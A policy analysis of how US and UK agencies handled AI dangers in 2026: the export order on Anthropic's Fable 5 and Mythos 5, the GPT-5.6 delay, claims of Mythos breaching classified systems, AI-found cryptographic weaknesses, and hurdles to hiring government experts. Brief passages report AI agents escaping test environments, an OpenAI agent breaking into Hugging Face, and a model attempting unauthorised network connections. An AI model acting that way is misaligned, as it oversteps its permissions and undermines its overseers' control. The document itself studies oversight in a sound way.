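Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. Amazon's finding was narrow, but one gap is a reason to suspect others, and nobody could rule out a serious one in a day. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, the danger might be large enough that a government would intervene if any other technology posed it. Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly, and other officials called the order a last resort.

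Withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm if hackers could get the same help from other models. In that case, the withdrawal would make sense only if officials feared something beyond what Amazon showed them. Such a fear can justify a pause of a few days while experts look for a wider gap, but it's a weaker reason to keep the models offline for more than two weeks.

Amazon's finding also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and relied instead on limiting access to vetted partners. A worry about who those partners were explains it better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in the talks about the safeguards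 and export controls. If Chinese access was an important reason for the order, Anthropic spent part of June addressing the wrong concern.

Other people saw the order as retaliation. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering", and the Pentagon's technology chief had called Amodei a liar on social media. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) adds to the impression of a personal quarrel, reporting that officials complained about the company's attitude and its choice of an outside security expert, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Officials will have trouble learning from a technical opinion if they judge it by the expert's politics.

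But several facts count against retaliation as the main explanation. Bessent and Wiles had been repairing relations with Anthropic since April, and the administration had approved the 111 organisations on its first list. It also lifted the controls within three weeks. Most importantly, it then delayed a model from OpenAI, whose chief executive sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France that month. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Bad feeling may have made officials less patient without being the reason they acted.

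Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard procedure for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate response. He notes that this would be a problem even if the government's technical case were sound. Without a procedure, officials end up taking one company's word over another's.

This explanation is the best supported, because most of the evidence for it is on the record. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place. The June order gave the agencies until August to design their process, so they could not have used it. Yet Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic Fable 5's release would be the first test of the order. They later accused the company of failing to "honor" it. Anthropic says the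 government had explicitly approved the release. Without a written procedure, it is hard to say what either side had promised.

Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers and protection against political and commercial pressure. Critics would expect the industry to capture the agency or presidents to politicise it. He replies that both dangers already exist when companies can influence a shutdown by privately calling cabinet secretaries.

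### An uncertain legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

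American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce has difficulty applying this to people who use Fable 5 over the internet, because they receive answers to their questions but never the model itself. The department itself said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not amount to a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a risk Anthropic has warned about. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument.

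The Trump administration had also given up a more ordinary tool in May 2025, when its Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have added the internal parameters of advanced models to the list of controlled items.

Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Commerce lifted the main controls a week later, so a judge may never rule on them. The legal question will matter again the next time an agency finds a real danger, because the developer could go to court while its model stays on sale.

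### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a quieter version of the same process. On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. A wider release was still on hold in early July, while OpenAI staff held daily technical discussions with officials. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, a post on his software blog, that by mid-July GPT-5.6 was competing with Fable 5 for subscribers.

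There is no public letter, licence requirement or assessment in this case. Transformer reports that CAISI was again only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval. Officials have not said what they tested or what persuaded them.

Officials also seem to have applied an unwritten standard. In mid-June an administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Two weeks later GPT-5.6 was under review. It may have surpassed that bar, or officials may have become more cautious after the dispute with Anthropic. The NSA's formal threshold was not due until August, so OpenAI had no agreed way to know in advance whether its model was above the bar.

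OpenAI's review was officially voluntary, but Kessler suggested otherwise at the July hearing. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the process in the June order. One person had already told Axios that the arrangement was in effect a licensing regime. The threat makes developers more likely to show the government their models, which CAISI could never require them to do. But it does not give the government more people who can test the models, and developers that fear a sudden ban may be more cautious about what they volunteer.

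Because the White House has kept the finished scheme private, outsiders cannot tell whether the next disputed model will get a more orderly review than GPT-5.6 did. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the detailed public government assessment came from Britain's AISI, not an American agency.

### The September pact and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the White House changed its approach again, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did. The pact responded to a danger that the June order had left out, since that order covered only cyber abilities, but it gave government analysts no stated role in examining that danger.

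Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the end of September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It has four leaders, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump said it would keep America ahead in a technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not say what powers it would have or who would oversee it.

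A single coordinator could be useful because, in June, many agencies had joined the talks and Bessent and the national cyber director had clashed over who should lead. Clayton also has access to secret intelligence that CAISI lacks. But the intelligence agencies mainly study foreigners, so he will have to get expertise on American models elsewhere.

By November the White House said it had formally established the force and that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The administration's public statement gave no date for the report. The council could give Trump technical advice from outside the agencies. However, Sacks, who had opposed the longer government review in the spring, joined the council after leaving his White House post. Readers will want to know who wrote the report and whether anyone dissented, though his membership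 does not mean it will be biased.

Two senators also tried to influence the force. Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds is a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes. In October Cantwell published her own principles for regulating AI, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

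The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter to Clayton dated 17 November. It asks the force to bring together developers, security companies, operators of critical infrastructure, NIST, CISA and the national laboratories. NIST would write methods for evaluating AI tools that defend networks, and CISA would help spread the tools. The letter cites a test in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China without permission, but says this does not establish deliberate malice. Trump had announced the force more than six weeks earlier, but the letter still urges it to "launch" a national effort, so it had apparently not started one that the senders thought adequate.

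Congress was slower to act than the White House. In late June a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, supporters wanted more funding, but a procedural rule tied to a spending ceiling stopped them. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million.

### Force without settled analysis

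The shutdown showed that the United States can cut off worldwide access to a leading model in little more than a day. Britain's AISI has no comparable power, although it publishes far better evidence about what models can do. But a government that knew almost nothing about Fable 5 could have sent Anthropic the same letter, so the speed and force of the response do not show that officials had analysed the danger well.

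US officials may have analysed the dangers in secret. The NSA had access to Mythos Preview from April, and if its reported push for export controls rested on two months of testing, Jassy's call may have affected only the timing. An assessment dated before 12 June would support this account, as would a written threshold that officials had applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither is public.

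The administration was clearly willing to act. It disliked regulation and said its first priority was innovation, yet it accepted complaints from allies and a public fight with a company worth nearly a trillion dollars. This does not show that it was willing to consider analysis, since tests are of little use to an official who would block or release a model whatever they found. The events of late June suggest that test results had some influence on American officials, who reportedly sent Anthropic back to improve its repair and then let the models return when the testers were satisfied.

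This evidence covers one year under one president, and the main case centres on one company, so it can't show how the United States will usually behave, let alone other states. The administration's spending plans give some indication of what it valued. The bureau that sent the June letter can stop models, and it wanted its enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million. Although export enforcement covers much more than AI, that increase was about ten times as large as the one the president requested for CAISI, which tests models.

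## How security agencies handled AI-found weaknesses in networks and cryptography

In December 2026 American and British agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption the internet relies on, and gave clear advice on how to respond. Earlier, in June, a US senator said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. That claim is much harder to judge because no agency has published any evidence for it. The NSA, which was involved in both cases, has far more technical staff than CAISI but still depended on AI companies for the models or the findings.

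### Senator Warner's account

Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee's page for the hearing, lists four witnesses, from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute. None represented the NSA or was in a position to confirm or correct his account.

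Senator Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of frontier models, which gave him a reason to choose the most striking version of what he was told. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which he said "thank God it was Anthropic" and warned against relying on voluntary testing when the next company might be less ethical.

The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June, and a week later people on social media were sharing it as proof that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then said "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out such caveats.

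Others soon repeated Joshi's informed guess as fact. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* stated that testers had paired Mythos with other tools in a simulated environment. It also dated the test to 11 June, the day of the hearing, and suggested that the test explained the next day's order against Anthropic's models. No official has publicly made that connection.

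In an Associated Press story of 23 June, carried by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an anonymous US official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

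The difference matters because finding a flaw is only an early step in breaking into a network. An attacker then has to write code that exploits the flaw, take control of a machine, and use it to reach others, preferably without being noticed. Many flaws are useless to an attacker because another defence blocks their use. Warner and the official both described something that took hours, but Warner was describing the end of this process and the official the beginning. The official did not say that Mythos later failed to break in.

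### What outsiders can check

The committee webcast the hearing, so it is easier to check what Warner said than whether it is true. *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026) points out that nobody has published an incident report, a technical bulletin or independent confirmation of how the test worked. Nobody has said which systems the test covered.

Anyone trying to judge the result would want to know several other things:

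- How many systems did the testers try, and how many did Mythos take over?
- Did it start with an account inside the network? Agencies usually keep classified systems off the internet, so an outside attacker would first need a way in.
- How much did human experts help?
- Were defenders watching?
- Did the NSA already know about some of the flaws, and has it fixed them?

AISI answers most such questions about its own cyber ranges. In its tests from the same spring, Mythos Preview took over a small simulated network in some attempts and failed in others. These results make a milder version of Warner's claim plausible, but they do not suggest that the model could reliably defeat nearly every classified system by itself. The two tests are hard to compare, though, because the NSA may have had better tools, more expert help or access to source code.

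More than 100 security specialists wrote to the administration asking it to lift the June order and questioning how special Mythos was. They called Anthropic's models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Many of them used such tools at work and wanted Mythos back. If other models are about as good, America's classified systems are exposed to more attackers, so the specialists' doubts about Mythos don't count against Warner.

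NSA staff or their partners ran the test, someone briefed Rudd, Rudd told Warner, and Warner compressed the result into a sentence. Rudd spent his career in special operations, and some senators had opposed his appointment because he lacked direct cyber experience. He presumably relied on specialists for the technical details. Any of these people could have dropped a qualification such as "found flaws in" without meaning to mislead. Politicians may therefore misunderstand a result even when the agency informing them has excellent analysts.

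However, the episode is fairly good evidence of willingness. The NSA used Mythos on its own networks while the Pentagon, its parent department, was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to Warner, the NSA's director also told a senator from the opposition party about an embarrassing result. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* summarises reports that the model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency in early trials.

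### Uneven access, and the work of fixing flaws

CISA, the agency that had to help everyone else defend themselves, got access to Mythos Preview later. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed CISA by April on what the model could do. CISA got the model only in the second week of June, and DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that even then it had no clear guidance from the White House.

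In late June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some NSA staff had also lost access to Anthropic's newest model. The government had therefore restricted access for some of its most experienced cyber analysts in the month when it most needed to understand what the model could do.

A model that finds software flaws quickly creates a lot of work for people, who must confirm each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, wait for a repair and get users to install it, ideally before an attacker finds the same flaw. Gold Eagle, an initiative begun in July 2026, is meant to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities. Such coordination could stop several agencies from reporting the same flaw and help maintainers deal with the worst flaws first.

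An agency that understands a flaw well can still do damage by hurrying to fix it. In October the maintainers of PHP, a language used by a large share of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with AI models. The following month the NSA's classified communications network went down. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the outage to work on patching PHP.

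### What counts as a weakness in cryptography

A weakness in cryptography can lie in mathematics that thousands of programs share, whereas most software flaws are mistakes in one program that a patch removes. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can take longer than anyone could wait.

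A cryptographic weakness is a way of solving the hard problem with less work than the designers expected. How much less makes all the difference. Suppose an attacker would have to try 2¹²⁸ keys, using a machine that tries a billion billion keys a second:

| Work needed after the discovery | Time on this machine |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ steps (no weakness) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁸ steps | About 10 million years |
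| 2⁶⁴ steps | About 18 seconds |

The second row describes a real weakness, since the attack has become a million times faster, but nobody's secrets are in danger yet. Cryptographers would still worry, because one shortcut often leads to another. So an agency can call a discovery valid and serious while saying that it poses no immediate threat.

Post-quantum cryptography was designed for a different danger, that a powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA and similar methods. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes the replacements as a family of algorithms built to withstand such machines. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 after a public competition lasting nearly eight years. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures,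 are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

In late 2026, AI models produced two separate sets of results, one on lattices, the mathematics behind those new standards, and the other on older cryptography now in use. News of the two came within days of each other, and they were easy to confuse.

### The published lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found. As The Record reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify the proofs line by line.

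The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. The number of steps grows with the size of the problem much more slowly than cryptographers want, though still faster than for problems that computers handle easily. For a problem of size *n*, a typical exponential attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, and a simple quasi-polynomial one takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. When *n* is 256, the exponential attack takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps and the quasi-polynomial one takes 2⁶⁴.

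A result like this could have been disastrous if it had applied to the new standards. Lean could verify that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still had to check whether those assumptions fit the systems governments and companies use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, did so in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) and found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

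The assessment is dated the same month as the papers, which came out on the last day of that month, so the panel probably saw the work before publication. NIST responded on 3 December in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, saying that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

NIST wrote those standards, so it had some interest in defending them. But anyone with the right training can read the papers and check both verdicts, which makes it risky for NIST to give false reassurance. Outsiders could not do the same for the government's assessment of Fable 5 in June.

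### The unpublished findings on cryptography in use

The second set of results is more worrying and far less public. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). They promptly told the US government and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

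The first public warning came on 2 December, three days before that statement. The NSA (2026) advised people who own, run or supply national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives two of the agency's reasons: adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An adversary who stores a message now can read it once a good enough attack appears, so a secret that has to last for 20 years may already be at risk.

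US agencies' public statements differed on how serious the threat was. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a notice. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

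The NSA's document and the joint statement are probably compatible. The NSA was writing for people who guard military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades, while the joint statement was about cryptography in general. A weakness could be significant for military and intelligence networks without being immediate or widespread. But officials published both documents on the same day and could have explained this in a sentence. A hospital or a small bank reading them would have had trouble deciding how quickly to act.

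Britain's NCSC was clearer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the United States had briefed the NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The NCSC saw no immediate threat and said that Anthropic's lattice papers were separate. It is part of GCHQ, which has expert codebreakers, so its confirmation is good evidence even though it learned of the discovery from an ally.

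Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the algorithms. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. In their statement, the companies did not say whether the findings affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

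| | Lattice results | Findings on cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What is public | Papers and machine-checked proofs | No methods, algorithms or dates of discovery |
| Who has assessed them publicly | Review panel and NIST | NSA, two other US bodies and NCSC |
| Main conclusion | The new standards are not broken | The weaknesses are real but not an immediate threat to the public |
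| Advice | Continue the move to post-quantum cryptography | Speed it up |

The newest accounts as of 6 December had not changed this picture. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent.

### Why cryptography was easier to judge

A claim to have broken a cipher is unusually easy to test. An agency can create a new key, hand over only the public part, and see whether the claimant recovers the secret. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Other cryptographers could run the attack themselves, which soon settled the question. When an attack is too slow to run in full, specialists can try it on smaller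 keys and check the mathematics for larger ones.

Nobody has a comparable test for whether a general model is dangerous. The answer depends on who uses the model, what safeguards and defenders could prevent harm, and how much harm is acceptable. In June, for example, outside experts and officials disagreed about how much Amazon's finding on Fable 5 mattered.

The agencies also had a remedy ready in December. NIST's standards had been available for two years, and the NSA (2026) had already announced new measures to protect national security systems under an executive order on quantum computing. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that one of the agency's deadlines for the change was due on 1 January anyway. Officials could urge a faster move without inventing a policy or settling exactly how bad the weaknesses were, because the advice was good if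 the attacks were likely to be practical in two years and still reasonable if it took ten.

Industry didn't resist either. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) lists eight companies that backed the NSA's advice, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. No company had to take a product off the market, so the agencies' good performance in December is only weak evidence that they would do well if a finding required stopping a popular model or admitting a mistake.

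Even this remedy was uncertain. The companies say the new standards rest on different mathematics from the weak algorithms, but the lattice papers attack part of that mathematics. If the attack on lattices had been strong enough to break ML-KEM, the NSA would have been urging people to move from one weakened system to another. Otto reports that specialists therefore value "agility", the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, more than confidence in any particular algorithm. Some systems already combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

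### Waiting for companies to report

The NSA and GCHQ have spent decades looking for weaknesses in codes, but two companies seem to have found some before they did. The agencies may already have known about them. GCHQ mathematicians invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics did, and the British government kept this secret until 1997. The NCSC described the December discovery as new, which suggests that it had not known about it, although an agency that had been exploiting a weakness would be unlikely to say so.

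The NSA calls for some caution because it both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it may want to use a weakness that it should warn people about. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the work could extend to breaking into Chinese and Iranian networks. The agency did warn people in December, but the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so the public cannot tell whether officials took days or months to issue the warning.

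The companies also looked for the weaknesses and reported them voluntarily. They point out in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research. A Chinese developer or criminal group whose model found the same weaknesses would have no obvious reason to tell the US government. In June, Warner had made much the same complaint about voluntary testing.

The NSA has tried to become less dependent on such reports. In August its deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing scheme. With access, the NSA's mathematicians could use the models to look for weaknesses themselves. To do this properly, they would need the developers' internal models, because the models that found the weaknesses announced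 in December had not been released.

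## Why expert analysis is hard to do inside government

A specialist at an American AI company who agreed to analyse an AI danger for the government might wait ten months or more to start classified work. Recruitment and security checks cause most of the delay, but faster hiring would not remove the other obstacles. Companies would still choose what to tell officials, secrecy would still stop outsiders from checking official claims, and political leaders would still sometimes prefer a particular answer. People have proposed remedies for most of these problems, each with its own drawbacks:

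| Obstacle | Proposed remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Slow hiring and clearances | A reserve of outside experts with clearances | They go back to the companies they assess |
| Too few permanent staff | A larger CAISI, at $67–155 million a year | Cost, and overlap with other agencies |
| Companies choose what to share | Licensed private auditors | Developers would pay them |
| Political pressure | An independent agency | Presidents and industry could still influence it |
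| Little expertise in Congress | A revived technology office | Overlap with the Government Accountability Office |

### One specialist's path into government

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) gives the most detailed account of the hiring problem. The researchers, from three organisations including the Institute for Law & AI, asked how quickly US agencies could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. They interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and searched public records to find where the experts work. They also compared the legal routes for temporary hiring by whom each covers, how long it takes, who pays, what work it allows and which conflict-of-interest rules apply.

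The study found capable teams in government, but they were small and overstretched. CAISI, which one interviewee called the government's leading group for assessing AI, had slightly more than 20 staff at the time. People who know both AI and a second field, such as biology or hacking, were especially scarce. One interviewee said the cyber agencies lacked staff who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity. Another thought the national laboratories had more expertise than people realise, though they also had trouble recruiting.

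Interviews like these are useful for explaining why hiring fails, but the findings depend on who agreed to talk. They also can't be used to determine how many experts are missing, which only the government could count properly.

An invented example shows how the rules work together. Dana, an American citizen, works for a leading AI developer, looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret signal can switch on. An agency suspects that an AI system that helps run the power grid has a backdoor, and wants her help for six weeks.

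The agency cannot borrow her from her employer. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows such loans, and lets the employer keep paying the salary, but it covers universities, nonprofits and similar bodies, not for-profit companies. The agency could instead appoint her as an expert or consultant, at a base rate of up to about $163,000 a year, but she could not then do work that its regular employees do. A Schedule A appointment allows a wider range of work, but the agency has to pay her whole salary, and some of these appointments are limited to 30 to 60 days a year.

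O'Brien and colleagues give these typical durations for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From application to job offer | 3–6 months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence | At least 6 months, often a year or more |
| Building pass, computer and accounts | A few weeks |

If the steps happen one after another, Dana starts about 10 to 19 months after applying. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 began and ended within three weeks. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would quadruple in under 10 months.

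Agencies can shorten the wait. A lower clearance, called Secret, usually takes several months. An interim clearance, based on an initial review, can save several more months. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so tightly that they can do little useful work.

A full clearance takes a long time partly because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and employers. Standards also vary, so one agency might overlook cannabis use from a few years ago while another would reject the applicant for it. People who move between agencies can wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept their existing clearance. Some of this looks wasteful, but the checks serve a purpose, because an AI specialist who knew weapons secrets would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

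Non-citizens cannot normally get a security clearance, which rules out many candidates from the start. Most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI expertise were born abroad, although some have since become citizens.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

The America First Policy Institute says that most federal employees can earn at most $250,600 a year including bonuses, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns over $500,000. On those figures, Dana would lose about $39,000 by taking a six-week appointment, which is bearable, but about $300,000 a year by taking a permanent job at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

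Dana could also work as an unpaid government consultant while her employer keeps paying her. The agency would then get an expensive expert for free, but her salary would come from a company with an interest in her findings.

Her shares are a harder problem, because American officials generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances. She might have to sell her stake in her employer or stay out of the case, and few people would sell valuable shares for six weeks of public service. Other restrictions could limit her work after she left government. She would face somewhat looser rules as a "special government employee", who may serve up to 130 days a year, but they would not remove the problem.

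Conflict-of-interest rules are strictest in the cases where the government most needs an expert from industry. If her employer built the suspect system, she may understand it better than anyone in government, but her finding could also change the value of her shares. An agency can waive the rules to get the best-informed analyst, but others then have a reason to doubt her conclusion.

### A reserve of outside experts

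O'Brien and colleagues recommend a National AI Reserve Corps. An agency would recruit people like Dana and get them clearances before any emergency, then train them with officials, perhaps twice a year. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs until an agency called them up. They would still wait months, but the wait would be over before a crisis began.

A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost just over $1 million. Pay, training and a permanent office would cost more. The America First Policy Institute suggests $100 million for a Pentagon version of the reserve.

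That reserve would build on the US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 that places 1,000 technical fellows in agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest online in its first month. Low pay therefore does not put everyone off, though this interest does not show how many of them can test a frontier model.

One objection is that employers will need their experts most during the same crisis in which the government needs them. Under current law, universities and nonprofits that lend staff can recall them at any time, and one academic said that institutions resist lending people even in normal times. Job protections like those for military reservists would help, because employers could not punish experts for serving when called up.

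Critics could also worry about industry capture, since the reservists would return to companies that their findings might help or hurt. Agencies could keep them away from cases involving their employers, or draw more reservists from federally funded research centres, where many staff already have clearances. Either remedy would exclude some of the people who know the newest models best.

The choice of agency matters too. In the study, several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security because of the department's bureaucracy and its other work. The White House has more prestige, but a new president might drop a programme based there.

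Contracts are another way to get help quickly. If an agency has already signed a general contract, it can order work from the supplier within weeks, or at most a month or two. Choosing a new supplier can take up to two years. Federal guidance requires agencies to keep enough expertise of their own to question a contractor's advice, so contracts cannot replace permanent staff. A reserve cannot replace them either, because someone has to notice the danger before anyone calls the reservists.

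### Information that stays in separate places

Hiring Dana would not give the agency the records of how her employer trained its models. Egan and colleagues want Congress to protect employees who report dangers and officials to prepare a plan to require testing and information-sharing if the voluntary system fails.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then warned that its own models had also escaped from test environments (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Officials can learn a lot from such admissions, but they cannot count the escapes that a company missed or kept quiet about.

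Agencies also fail to pool the expertise they have. People interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues said that the government has no complete list of its AI security specialists with clearances, and that agencies often do not know what skills other agencies have. In an emergency, several agencies might compete for the same few people. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that each agency make an inventory of its expertise, which they think could be done within months and without a new law.

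An inventory would be cheap, but it would also be useful to foreign spies, so whoever kept it would have to protect it well. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from weighing the evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew most about enrichment, thought they were probably for something else, and investigators concluded after the war that they were for rockets. In the public version of their assessment, the agencies disclosed that some specialists disagreed, but not that these specialists included the government's own experts on enrichment.

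Readers in 2002 would have judged the secret analysis differently if they had known who dissented, even though they could not have repeated the analysis themselves. Officials could publish that kind of information about AI assessments without revealing how to misuse a model. For Fable 5, they could have said which office tested Amazon's finding, when, and whether any other office disagreed.

### When leaders want a particular answer

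Leaders who favour an industry may not want to hear that its product is dangerous. When BSE, a fatal cattle disease, appeared in Britain in 1986, one ministry was responsible both for supporting farming and for much of food safety. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that officials had restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987, and that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. More than 170 people in Britain died of the human form of the disease.

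Yet the inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, and that the ministry had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense. Officials had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote. So even leaders who aren't corrupt may hold back analysis if they are confident that the danger is small and worried that the public will panic.

The evidence that American leaders avoid findings about AI is mixed. The Trump administration removed a CAISI director after four days and paused CAISI's public reports on models, but the testing continued. The administration seems to have cared more about who spoke about the results than about avoiding them. The Department of Homeland Security also disbanded its AI safety and security board in March 2025. The department lost expert advice, but that advice was not independent because the board included leaders of the AI industry.

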